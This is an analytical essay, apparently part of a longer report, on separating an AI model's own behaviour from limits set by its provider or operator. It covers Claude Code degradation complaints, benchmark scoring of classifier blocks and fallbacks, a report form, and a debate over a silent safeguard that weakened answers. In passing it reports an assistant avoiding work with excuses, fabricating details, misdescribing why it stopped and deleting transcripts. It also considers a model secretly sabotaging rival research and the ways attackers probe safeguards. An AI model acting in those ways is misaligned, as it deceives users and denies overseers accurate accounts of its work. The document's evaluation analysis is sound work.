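The ratio for the good period is also based on much less data. The published percentages imply about 1,160 edits between 30 January and 12 February, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. A few unusual jobs could have raised the early ratio considerably. It fell from 21.8 in the first few days to 6.3 the following week, before any change that Anthropic has acknowledged.

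Some of the totals are doubtful as well. Vanik reports that his requests to the model rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, and blames much of the increase on wasted work. But he reports typing 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February count must be far too low. Counts from session files can also be too high. *Between the Commits* (2026), another study of Claude Code transcripts, found that the files often repeat earlier events after the program condenses a long conversation. Vanik removed duplicate requests but doesn't mention removing duplicate tool calls. Duplicates would distort the ratio of reads to edits less than the totals, as long as they affected both about equally.

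The phrase filter is weaker evidence than the ratio. Vanik added each phrase after Claude had used it to avoid work, so the filter was bound to catch failures from March more easily than any from January. He doesn't explain how he got the count of zero before 8 March. The zero is informative if he ran the finished list over his old transcripts, but not if the filter didn't exist yet.

The filter also matched words without checking whether Claude's statements were true. It treated any mention of a "pre-existing" problem as an excuse, because Vanik's project rules assumed that every test had passed before Claude started. Another developer, replying under bcherny's post, said Claude had correctly described some faults in his projects as pre-existing. The filter would have counted those reports as failures. It could also miss failures, because it let Claude stop on the second attempt whatever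 the message contained.

Vanik's own data offer little support for his suspicion that Anthropic rationed reasoning according to demand. Before the company hid the reasoning, the longest hourly median signature was 2.6 times the shortest. Afterwards it was 8.8 times the shortest, which he took as a sign of rationing. But the longest median came from 1 a.m., an hour with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6 again.

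### Turns with no reasoning

The strongest evidence about the model came from Anthropic. Another user had sent Cherny five transcripts of bad sessions, and Cherny checked them against the company's records. Every request had been sent at high effort, so the lower default couldn't be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, while its answers were correct on the turns where it had reasoned at length. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was probably giving some turns too little reasoning, and said his team was investigating with the people responsible for the model.

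Five transcripts chosen because they went badly can't show how often this happened. Cherny also didn't report how many turns without reasoning went fine. If most did, the lack of reasoning would explain less than it seems to. But he compared turns in the same sessions, at the same effort and in the same product, which rules out many other explanations.

Responsibility is divided here because Anthropic turned on adaptive thinking, but the model decides how much to reason in that mode, and it sometimes did no reasoning when it needed some. A developer using Opus 4.6 in the same mode through the API would presumably have seen the same thing, so by the convention used so far this is a disposition of the model. Willison (2026) summarised the postmortem by writing that the models "were not to blame", which is fair for the three causes Anthropic listed. But the postmortem doesn't mention adaptive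 thinking, and Cherny's finding suggests that the model was partly to blame in at least some sessions.

Users who turned adaptive thinking off reported mixed results. One described a huge improvement. Another, who had supplied the five transcripts, soon posted three more bad sessions, including one in which Claude answered without doing any research. Neither user compared the two settings on the same tasks.

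### What users and Anthropic could each find out

Vanik's records show that Claude read much less before editing in his sessions, and that most of the change came in February. Benchmarks could easily have missed this change. *The Claude Code Nerf* notes that an independent daily test of Claude Code was still reporting normal results when the complaint became public. The records also contained enough evidence to prompt a detailed reply from Anthropic, which may be their most useful result.

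Users could not find the caching bug from their own transcripts, or look up the effort level and amount of reasoning for each request in Anthropic's records. They could sometimes read the system prompt. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who said the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after 20 April. The wording he quoted, "short and concise", differs from the line Anthropic removed, so he and the company may both be right.

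Anthropic's motives are harder to establish. Vanik paid $400 for March usage that he estimated would have cost $42,121 at standard API prices, so the company had an obvious incentive to make Claude reason less. It told Axios that the lower effort default had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026), but no one outside the company can check that.

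The February decline remains unexplained. Adaptive thinking, the new model, an unnoticed change to the harness and a few unusual weeks of work could have caused it, alone or together. Vanik reported that the problem continued with adaptive thinking off, which is evidence against that cause, but he didn't publish a comparison. Separate figures for each model and project would help, as would a longer record of normal variation. The January transcripts could have provided that record, but according to Vanik, Claude deleted them.

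## How to record the finding in a benchmark or safety report

Most people who read a benchmark score or a safety report entry never see the transcripts behind it, so they are unlikely to notice if the evaluator has named the wrong cause.

An evaluator can misreport a finding by attributing to the model a limit that its provider or operator set. Suppose a classifier blocks half the questions in a test of dangerous biology, and the evaluator records the blocks as wrong answers. The record then understates the model's capability, which matters if someone later steals the weights or gets past the classifier. If the provider loosens the classifier a month later, the score rises and the model appears to have improved when it hasn't changed. Developers may also waste time trying to train away behaviour that didn't come from the model.

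The opposite error is to excuse the model's misbehaviour as an operator limit. If an assistant lies about why it stopped and the evaluator attributes it all to a quota, nobody looks for the same behaviour in other products that use the same weights. Five such cases in five products might form a pattern, but only if someone recorded them. This error probably lasts longer in a safety record than wrongly blaming the model, because a provider often has the logs and the motive to dispute an undeserved bad score, while nobody has much reason to reopen a case that an evaluator has explained away.

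### Three ways to score a blocked question

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that screened requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The API, which most evaluators used, refused flagged requests unless the evaluator had turned on this fallback. Evaluators therefore had to decide how to score blocked questions.

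| Scoring choice | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Count the block as a failure | How often does a customer without fallback get a correct answer? |
| Accept the fallback model's answer | How often does a customer with fallback get a correct answer, whichever model wrote it? |
| Report only untouched tasks, which Fable 5 did alone | How well does Fable 5 do on the tasks its classifiers leave alone? |

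None of these shows how well the underlying model could answer the blocked questions. That requires testing the model without the classifiers. Anthropic had a version without them, Claude Mythos 5, but did not release it publicly, so independent evaluators couldn't run that test.

### What the choice did to Fable 5's scores

Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores using two of these methods. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions as a fallback, and 55.56 per cent when every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives both figures and reports that counting refusals as failures moved the model from second place to 94th. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) shows the higher score and lists GPQA as one of four benchmarks that fallback mainly affected.

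The two scores together show that Fable 5 was not bad at science, although the lower score alone would suggest it was. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the whole difference of 37.6 points, so the classifiers blocked at least 37.6 per cent of the questions. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4 per cent of them itself. It answered 55.56 per cent of all the questions correctly, so it got at least 89 per cent of the ones it answered right (55.56/62.38).

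The same change barely lowered the company's overall index, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. An average over many tests can hide a limit that strongly affects a few subjects, so an evaluator who reports a small overall effect should also report which subjects the blocks affected.

Another testing company, Artificial Analysis (2026), published a blended score that counted Opus 4.8's answers wherever fallback occurred. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and ranked first. Fallback occurred in about 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic had put the rate at under 5 per cent of sessions on average, but ordinary customers presumably ask fewer difficult science questions than benchmarks contain.

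Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 53 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, with fallback to Opus 4.8 on 9 per cent of tasks. Counting those tasks as failures would leave a score of at least 44 per cent. The drop would probably be nearer four points than nine, because Opus 4.8 scored below 46 per cent on the whole exam and so probably got many of those questions wrong.

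Agents' Last Exam, a separate benchmark with a similar name, gives agents long professional tasks. In the main results of Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, Fable 5 passed 22.0 per cent of tasks in Claude Code, compared with 24.0 per cent for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 15.8 per cent for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* splits the Fable 5 score:

| Tasks | Pass rate |
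|---|---|
| Untouched, with Fable 5 doing all the work | 22.8% |
| Diverted, with Opus 4.8 doing some or all of the work | 17.6% |
| All tasks | 22.0% |

The article reports a score of 23.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, still slightly ahead of Fable 5's untouched result. Blocks and diversions therefore don't explain why Fable 5 failed to come first.

The article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of tasks, but the pass rates of 22.8 and 17.6 per cent average 22.0 only if about 15 per cent of tasks were diverted. The two shares may come from different sets of runs or from different ways of counting refusals. Publishing the number of tasks in each group would have prevented the confusion. The scores are now mostly of historical interest, since Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* reports a best result of 45.9 per cent on a later version of the exam.

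Some organisations published no score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions. A provider's data policy can therefore be the reason for a blank in a results table, and the report should explain this in a footnote.

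### One run, three scores

The largest effect appeared with a later model. In September 2026, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a score of 22.90 per cent on SRE Bench, which fell to 10.69 per cent when tasks that had used a fallback model counted as failures. Fallback had helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. These figures are enough to work out the untouched score as well:

| Scoring choice | Tasks passed | Score |
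|---|---|---|
| Accept fallback | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Count fallback as failure | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Untouched tasks only | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The highest score is almost four times the lowest, even though the model, tasks and answers are the same. An evaluator who turns fallback on and records which tasks used it can calculate all three scores from one run, so there is little reason to publish only one. For agents, the failure score is approximate, because an agent that was refused might have tried again and succeeded without the fallback.

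The effect can be smaller. Vals AI (2026) found that counting fallbacks as failures lowered Claude Opus 5's score on a test of command-line work from 84.64 to 81.27 per cent, and its score on a general knowledge test by only 0.01 points.

The untouched score covers only the tasks that the classifiers did not affect, so it can be a less fair measure of the model than it looks. In SRE Bench, the 67 remaining tasks may have been easier than the other 195. To make the score useful, an evaluator should report how other models did on those same 67 tasks.

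Sometimes refusals leave too few answers to score. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 items on RareBench, a set of medical cases. The researchers discarded one answer that they couldn't read automatically, which left six to score. Very little can be learned about the model's ability from six answers, so the real result was the refusal rate of 99.4 per cent, as the paper recognises.

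The best figure for someone choosing a product is the score for the setup they would buy, with fallback set as they would use it. Someone estimating the model's abilities should start from the score on tasks that weren't blocked and treat the blocked tasks as missing data. In a safety report, a low score that depends on blocks is evidence about the classifiers and shouldn't count as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous skill.

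### When a block counts as success

Tests of knowledge usually penalise a refusal. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every refusal, unreadable answer and missing output as wrong. This keeps the number of questions the same for every model and stops a model from raising its accuracy by skipping hard ones. By contrast, *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, does not score calls that return nothing because of a rate limit, network fault or timeout, and reports them separately.

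Safety tests can count a provider's block as a good result. *BioDisclose* (2026), which measures how much dangerous biological information a system gives away, assigns the lowest disclosure level to requests that the provider blocks. That is reasonable for a test of the whole product, because the user received nothing. A second analysis leaves out the blocked requests, which gives a better idea of how the model behaves when it is allowed to answer. An evaluator who quoted only the main result as evidence that the model is well trained would be crediting the model for requests that the provider's filter blocked.

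Counting service blocks as refusals can change which of two models looks more cautious. In the study of refusals by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 110 of 200 harmful requests (55 per cent) in its own words, and the provider's service blocked another 19. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B, which had no such blocks, refused 63 per cent. Including the blocks raises Gemini's rate to 64.5 per cent, slightly above Qwen3-32B's.

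*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports separate rates for refusals by the model, blocks by the provider and attempts that went ahead, all as shares of the same total. Readers can add the refusals and blocks together to judge the product, or look at the refusals alone to judge the model.

### Recording who answered

Evaluators can separate these cases only if their software records the information needed to tell them apart. AISI's open-source evaluation tool, Inspect, does this for Claude models. According to AISI's *Fallbacks*, the tool by default treats a refusal like any other output and scores the task. The score is typically zero, which looks the same as a genuine failure. An evaluator who keeps the default and reads only the final scores will unintentionally count blocks as failures.

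When a model refuses a request, Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` setting marks the task as an error and records the refusal's category. On its own, this setting normally stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal, so the evaluator also has to configure Inspect to continue after errors. Another setting, `fallback_models`, retries a refused request on another Claude model. Inspect then records which model the evaluator requested, which one answered, and how many requests in each task used the fallback. It also detects later turns that go straight to the fallback model without a new refusal.

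AISI says that when a fallback succeeds, the API doesn't report the category of the original refusal, but Anthropic's newer documentation describes a fallback marker that does include it. The fallback setting works only through Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Inspect ignores the setting and shows a warning, so two teams could run the same command on different clouds and end up using different scoring choices.

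A provider's published fallback rate can't replace a log of which model served each request. *Permission Denied* (2026) kept such a log while testing coding agents in restricted environments. Opus 4.8 answered at least once in 27.6 per cent of 801 trials with Fable 5, while Anthropic had reported 20.9 per cent for the same benchmark. The restricted environments may explain the difference, by leading the agents to send more requests that looked suspicious. Opus 4.8 also served 29.9 per cent of all requests, so it did much of the work credited to Fable 5.

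An evaluator who doesn't know the settings can still misread a log. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* counted 1,945 refused items across all its benchmarks, and the log listed Fable 5 as the model for each one. The paper noted that this contradicted Anthropic's release documentation, which said flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8. The observation is sound, but the likely explanation is that fallback through the API was optional and the researchers hadn't turned it on. Recording "fallback not enabled" would have been more accurate than reporting that fallback didn't work.

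### When the judge is blocked

A provider can also block the judge model that grades the answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports this in tests of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Claude was the judge, and it never returned a score for two of the six safety questions. The API gave "refusal" as the stop reason regardless of what the tested model had written.

The software averaged the four remaining scores without indicating that two were missing. This affected every model in the table equally, so the ranking may have been fair for the four scored questions. But those four were presumably milder, because the judge's provider had blocked the other two. The researchers corrected the report by showing the number of scored answers in each cell and adding a count of the judge's refusals.

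They describe Claude as refusing to grade, but that stop reason normally comes from a classifier, so even this careful correction may wrongly attribute the refusal to the model. Li and colleagues lost 17 of their 3,200 responses, about 0.5 per cent, because GPT-5.5 refused to classify them. They don't say whether the model or a filter was responsible. This loss hardly affects their averages, but similar losses could matter in a study of the most extreme requests, where a judge is most likely to refuse.

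Inspect lets an evaluator treat the tested agent's refusals as errors without doing the same for the grader's. This keeps the evaluation running when the grader refuses, but the evaluator then needs to count the grader's refusals, or they will leave the same gap in the results.

### Naming the product that was tested

Shortly before the US midterm elections in November 2026, NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which reported on a test of seven AI products with questions about how to vote. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 per cent of all answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for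 example about a deadline. Claude did worst, with about one in three answers wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards can't explain much of the error rate, although "comparable" could cover a fairly wide range.

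Most of the cases so far involve a limit that made an answer worse. Here the provider argued that the test had left out safeguards that would have made the answers better. Both sides could be right about the setup they had in mind. A voter would normally use the website or the app, while a company building a help line for voters would use the developer interface and might get none of Anthropic's election safeguards. Neither could tell from "Claude gave wrong answers a third of the time" which product had the problem. Separate error rates for the two interfaces, with the model version and whether web search was on, would have settled most of the dispute.

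The test date also matters, because a provider can change the safeguards without changing the model's name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later brought it back with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning version scored 54.8 per cent on a software engineering benchmark, about ten points below its score in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 per cent. The score on a separate test of office work barely changed, from 43.6 to 43.3 per cent.

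Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which flagged more harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. The results are consistent with this, since a general decline in the model should have affected the office tasks too. Counting the diagnosis tasks sent to Opus 4.8 in each version would make the case much stronger.

### A reporting form

A short note in the benchmark entry can record the necessary information. For the SRE Bench result, it might read: "We ran Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API in September 2026 at maximum effort, with fallback to Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Fallback occurred on 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.9 per cent with fallback, 10.7 per cent with fallback counted as failure, and 41.8 per cent on the 67 tasks without fallback."

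A report about an assistant's behaviour needs more space, so the form below has a separate line for each kind of claim. The entries continue the invented case of the researcher with sixty trial reports and add invented results.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | The assistant delivered fewer than sixty rows, with no error message, in 18 of 60 runs. All 18 tables ended between rows 24 and 28. In five of them, the assistant called this a natural place to pause. |
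| Serving conditions | *Seen by the researcher:* operator's web app, paid plan, model name in the menu, memory and custom instructions off, new conversation each time, 2 to 20 November. *Stated by the operator:* standard reasoning effort. *Unknown:* system prompt, length cap, routing. |
| Comparisons run | Same job through the provider's API, alternating with the app: 6 of 60 runs stalled, at points between rows 9 and 51. Difference of 20 points (95 per cent interval 6 to 34). Twenty-report job in the app: 20 of 20 runs finished. |
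| Causes still possible | *In the app:* a length cap, an instruction to wind up long jobs, lower effort than stated, lost context. *In the model:* a tendency to stop partway, which could explain the API stalls and some of those in the app. |
| Confidence | High that the app stalls more often than the API. About 65 per cent that a cap or instruction causes most of the extra stalls. No view on whether anyone intended them. |

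The observed behaviour comes first because it should stay true whatever the cause turns out to be. If the operator later confirms a length cap, the researcher can change only the last two lines. Vanik's complaint about Claude Code would have benefited from separating behaviour from cause, because its title named a cause and Anthropic's first reply mostly addressed that cause.

The assistant's remark about a natural place to pause goes under observed behaviour. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that models often present such explanations confidently, as if they were factual accounts.

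The confidence line has three parts because the evidence for each is different. The comparison with the API is strong evidence that the two setups differ. The 65 per cent figure is a judgement based on how close together the app's tables stopped, and it is not higher because lower effort or lost context could also explain the result.

The six stalls through the API need a separate report. The app's system prompt can't have caused them, and they occurred at scattered points, so they may have a different cause from the stalls in the app. If the researcher put all 24 stalls in one report, a confirmed cap in the app would seem to explain them all, and readers would miss a possible tendency of the model to stall.

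### Where the report goes

Some existing schemes cover much of this information. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for flaws in AI systems, adapted from security researchers' reports of software bugs. It includes the system and its version, the time of the problem and a description that lets others reproduce it. The researcher could copy most of the form into such a report. The lines on unknown conditions and remaining causes matter more when the report is public, because only the provider can look up the missing details.

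Legal schemes for reporting incidents have a much higher threshold. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, and an unfinished table is nowhere near that serious. The provider has to report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This wording is still a useful precedent because it allows a report before anyone has proved the cause. But the link is to the AI system as a whole, so a report could meet the test without showing whether the model or the product around it was responsible.

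Even a specialist reviewer may not be able to fill in every line. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This matters because limited capabilities will stop being a protection as models improve.

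METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public evidence would have rated the monitoring too highly without knowing it. For the same reason, the form's serving conditions separate what the researcher saw from what the operator stated. The operator's statement that it used "standard reasoning effort" may be true, but lower effort remains a possible cause until someone can check the statement.

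## What providers should disclose, and the case for silent limits

The researcher's form needs a line for unknown conditions because only the operator and the provider can look them up. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice, and how much of this information operators and providers should disclose to users became a public argument.

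### Three visible safeguards and a silent one

In its launch announcement of 9 June, Anthropic said it would switch to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post written the next day, quotes the company's promise about these switches: "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

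Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the system card. It covered work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user.

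The card named three methods: "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. As described in the first section, steering vectors shift the model's internal numbers, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning attaches a small trained add-on. Anthropic didn't say when it would use each one. None of these methods involves a second model, so no fallback would appear in the record.

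Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The share of requests affected within those organisations could be far higher. It would be about 3 per cent if they sent 1 per cent of all traffic, and about 30 per cent if they sent only 0.1 per cent.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 still discusses the silent version of the safeguard in a section on the model's welfare. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model, but the launched version did not increase distress on the company's measures. Anthropic had therefore removed at least one sign that might have revealed the safeguard, although its stated concern was the model's welfare.

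### The reversal

Objections began within hours, and Fortune collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about its effect on medical research that depends on machine learning. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

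Some critics objected to the restriction itself and others mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though he found them frustrating, and criticised the hidden one most strongly.

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", a phrase it had also used in April about Claude Code's effort setting. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

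Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The change log lists the altered sections but doesn't include the original passage, so anyone looking for it now has to rely on copies other people made.

The press report *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the silent version as a switch to a less capable model, but the original card had expressly ruled that out. The difference matters to an evaluator because identity tests like those described earlier might catch a secret switch to Opus 4.8, but a slightly weakened Fable 5 could well pass as Fable 5.

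### How the safeguard works now

In the revised card, Anthropic (2026) treats work on frontier models like the other three subjects. The apps show a labelled answer from Opus, and the API returns a refusal unless the developer has turned on fallback. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back and record the switch as an event in the session.

The API labels this category "frontier_llm". In its developer documentation, Anthropic applies the arrangement to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and promises that fallbacks will be visible whether the developer or Anthropic chooses the second model. For its *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the system with Opus 5 taking over after blocks on AI research and biology, and Opus 4.8 after blocks on cybersecurity.

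Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but not the one for AI development. Anthropic may have left it out to keep the summary short. The visible fallback is well documented for Fable 5.1 and is probably the same in 5.2.

### The case for silence

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement to developers, which Willison preserved. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. An invisible one "can be targeted more narrowly", so the company could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

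Silent limits can be targeted more narrowly than visible ones. When a block is visible, someone looking for a way round it learns that they have crossed the boundary and can reword the request until it falls just outside. To catch the reworded requests, the provider has to widen the boundary, which also blocks more harmless work. If nobody can tell where the boundary is, the provider can keep it close to the requests it wants to stop.

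Some evidence supports this. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change, and a reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was soon switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader said the answer was good enough that they would not have realised this without the notice.

But the extra false positives may not have lasted. By September, Anthropic included frontier_llm among the categories in which it measured few false positives. Anthropic made this measurement itself and described the volume of errors without giving a rate. The result still suggests that the company could make a visible safeguard reasonably precise within about three months.

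Hiding the limit probably didn't save much time either. Anthropic already had a visible fallback for three other subjects, and the day after the launch it promised to extend that fallback to the fourth within the week. According to the revised card, the company put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable sooner. So it could have released the model at about the same time with a visible safeguard, though with more false positives in the first months.

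The most serious argument for silent limits is that they give attackers less feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that automated attacks often send many versions of a request and learn from which ones the safeguard blocks. An answer that is slightly worse than it might have been is a much poorer signal. In the comments, one reader thought a well-funded state group would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers anyway. Another doubted that people who had never seen the model at full strength could do so.

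The second reader is right about a single answer. A rival laboratory could detect more, because it can afford thousands of runs on problems where it already knows what good work looks like. Silence would probably slow such a group down without stopping it. A student or a small safety team, with one project and no reference model, would be much less likely to notice the limits, even though Anthropic has the least reason to fear them.

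A provider has other ways to discourage probing. Anthropic says it charges for blocked frontier_llm requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. The charge would do little to deter a rich rival, but it makes trying thousands of variations more expensive while leaving the block visible. A provider can also keep its detection secret without changing the answer, for example by flagging an account for a person to review.

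### Why the more dangerous subjects had visible limits

If silence makes a safeguard harder to defeat, one would expect Anthropic to have used it for biological weapons and hacking, where a failure could do the most harm. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic didn't, but does not answer the question.

One possible answer is that silent errors in those subjects would be too dangerous. A security engineer who asks for flaws in a program and gets a deliberately poor search may conclude that the program is safe. A doctor might act on a secretly weakened answer about an infection. These dangers are a good reason for visible limits in biology and cybersecurity. But a wrong answer about training infrastructure also wastes money and can spoil research, which is a weaker but similar reason to make limits visible there.

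Anthropic's statement suggests a more ordinary explanation, that its classifier for AI development was new. The company had worked for longer on the ones for biology and cybersecurity and may have considered them robust enough to show. This fits the dates, but it would mean that Anthropic kept the new limit silent to meet a release date, rather than because the danger required it.

Commercial interest is a third possibility. The people most affected by the silent safeguard were building products that might compete with Anthropic's, and they would presumably have complained or left if they had known about it. Nothing published shows that this influenced the decision.

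Later events don't favour silence much either. In June, someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which led to US export controls on the model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. People can therefore defeat a visible safeguard, but Anthropic responded with a better classifier and kept the fallback visible, even though the US government had just intervened on this subject.

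### The case against silence

Users can't report a mistake they don't know about. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's visible biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, The Next Web). If the safeguard had been silent, the same fault could have gone on spoiling harmless work. Anthropic can also look for errors in its own logs, and there is no public record of how much users' complaints contributed to the August change. But Anthropic can seldom tell from a log why somebody asked a question, and the user can often explain.

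The safeguard also harmed safety research. Many safety researchers train models or study their internals, which is close to the work it covered. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that several of them couldn't tell whether it would affect them and hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. The report draws on conversations with friends in the first 24 hours, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general, but the uncertainty was real because Anthropic had given them no way to check.

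Evaluators had a worse problem, because Anthropic's safeguard would have looked almost the same from outside as sabotage by the model. In the system card, Anthropic considers the danger that a misaligned model might secretly undermine research at other AI developers. A team that caught Fable 5 giving poor help with a training pipeline could not have known whether the cause was a dangerous disposition in the model or a company policy. If most teams came to assume it was policy, they could easily miss a model that really was sabotaging their work. This seems the best reason to rule out silently weakening answers, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Anthropic.

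*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also predicts that users would start to doubt their assistants generally. To illustrate how far the doubt could spread, suppose, with invented figures, that 3 per cent of requests concern machine learning, that only these requests can get weakened answers, and that the model answers 10 per cent of the others poorly through ordinary error.

| Out of every million requests | Number |
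|---|---|
| Concern machine learning | 30,000 |
| Silently weakened, all with poor results | 300 |
| Poor answers from ordinary error | 2,970 |

The safeguard would then cause about 9 per cent of the poor answers, so a user who blamed Anthropic for one would usually be wrong, but could never tell when they were right. If a visible safeguard had to catch ten times as many requests to be equally robust, 3,000 would go to Opus 4.8, which would be a real disadvantage for those users. Users who sent the other 27,000 requests would know that the safeguard had not affected their answers.

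The complaint about commercial interest is harder to assess because making a limit visible doesn't remove the conflict. Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company told Fortune that such terms are standard in the industry. It also gave national-security reasons, such as preventing foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI raised an objection that applies equally to a visible block: Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and the company's lead would grow.

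A visible limit lets outsiders check its scope. If Anthropic extended the category from pretraining pipelines to any work on rival products, customers would see more blocks and could tell each other about them. When the limit was silent, outsiders had only the company's estimate of 0.03 per cent, and they would have needed many thousands of requests to check it.

Anthropic deserves some credit for describing the safeguard, because outsiders might never have found out about it otherwise. The description is on page 13 of the revised card, so it was easier to find than some of the coverage implied, although few customers open a 319-page document. Another provider could see the reaction and wrongly decide to leave such a passage out. Customers can reduce that incentive by treating an undisclosed limit as much worse than a disclosed one they dislike.

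On this evidence, a silent safeguard was a poor choice for Fable 5. Compared with a visible one, it at most reduced false positives for a few months and was somewhat harder to probe. But it also made the model's poor answers across a whole field of research impossible to interpret.

### How much to reveal

Disclosure can range from a sentence in a policy document to an independent inspection. The levels below have different drawbacks, and the aviation research supports some better than others.

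| What the provider reveals | Benefit | Cost | Support from the cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a kind of limit exists | Users know to consider it | Draws some attention to the safeguard | Pilots were unaware of gaps in their knowledge of the automation |
| That it acted on this answer | Users don't blame the model, and can report errors | Gives feedback to people probing it; frequent notices are easy to ignore | None of the three Asiana pilots noticed that the autothrottle had changed mode |
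| Which category it acted on | Users can see whether the block was a mistake | More precise feedback; can sound like an accusation | "Invalid Entry" didn't help pilots correct what they had typed |
| Which model answered | Evaluators credit the right model | May expose attempts to save money | "33" and "3.3" looked alike on the panel at Strasbourg |
| What changed, and when | Users can compare a decline with the dates | Takes work; may reveal business plans | Software versions at one airline accepted different entries |
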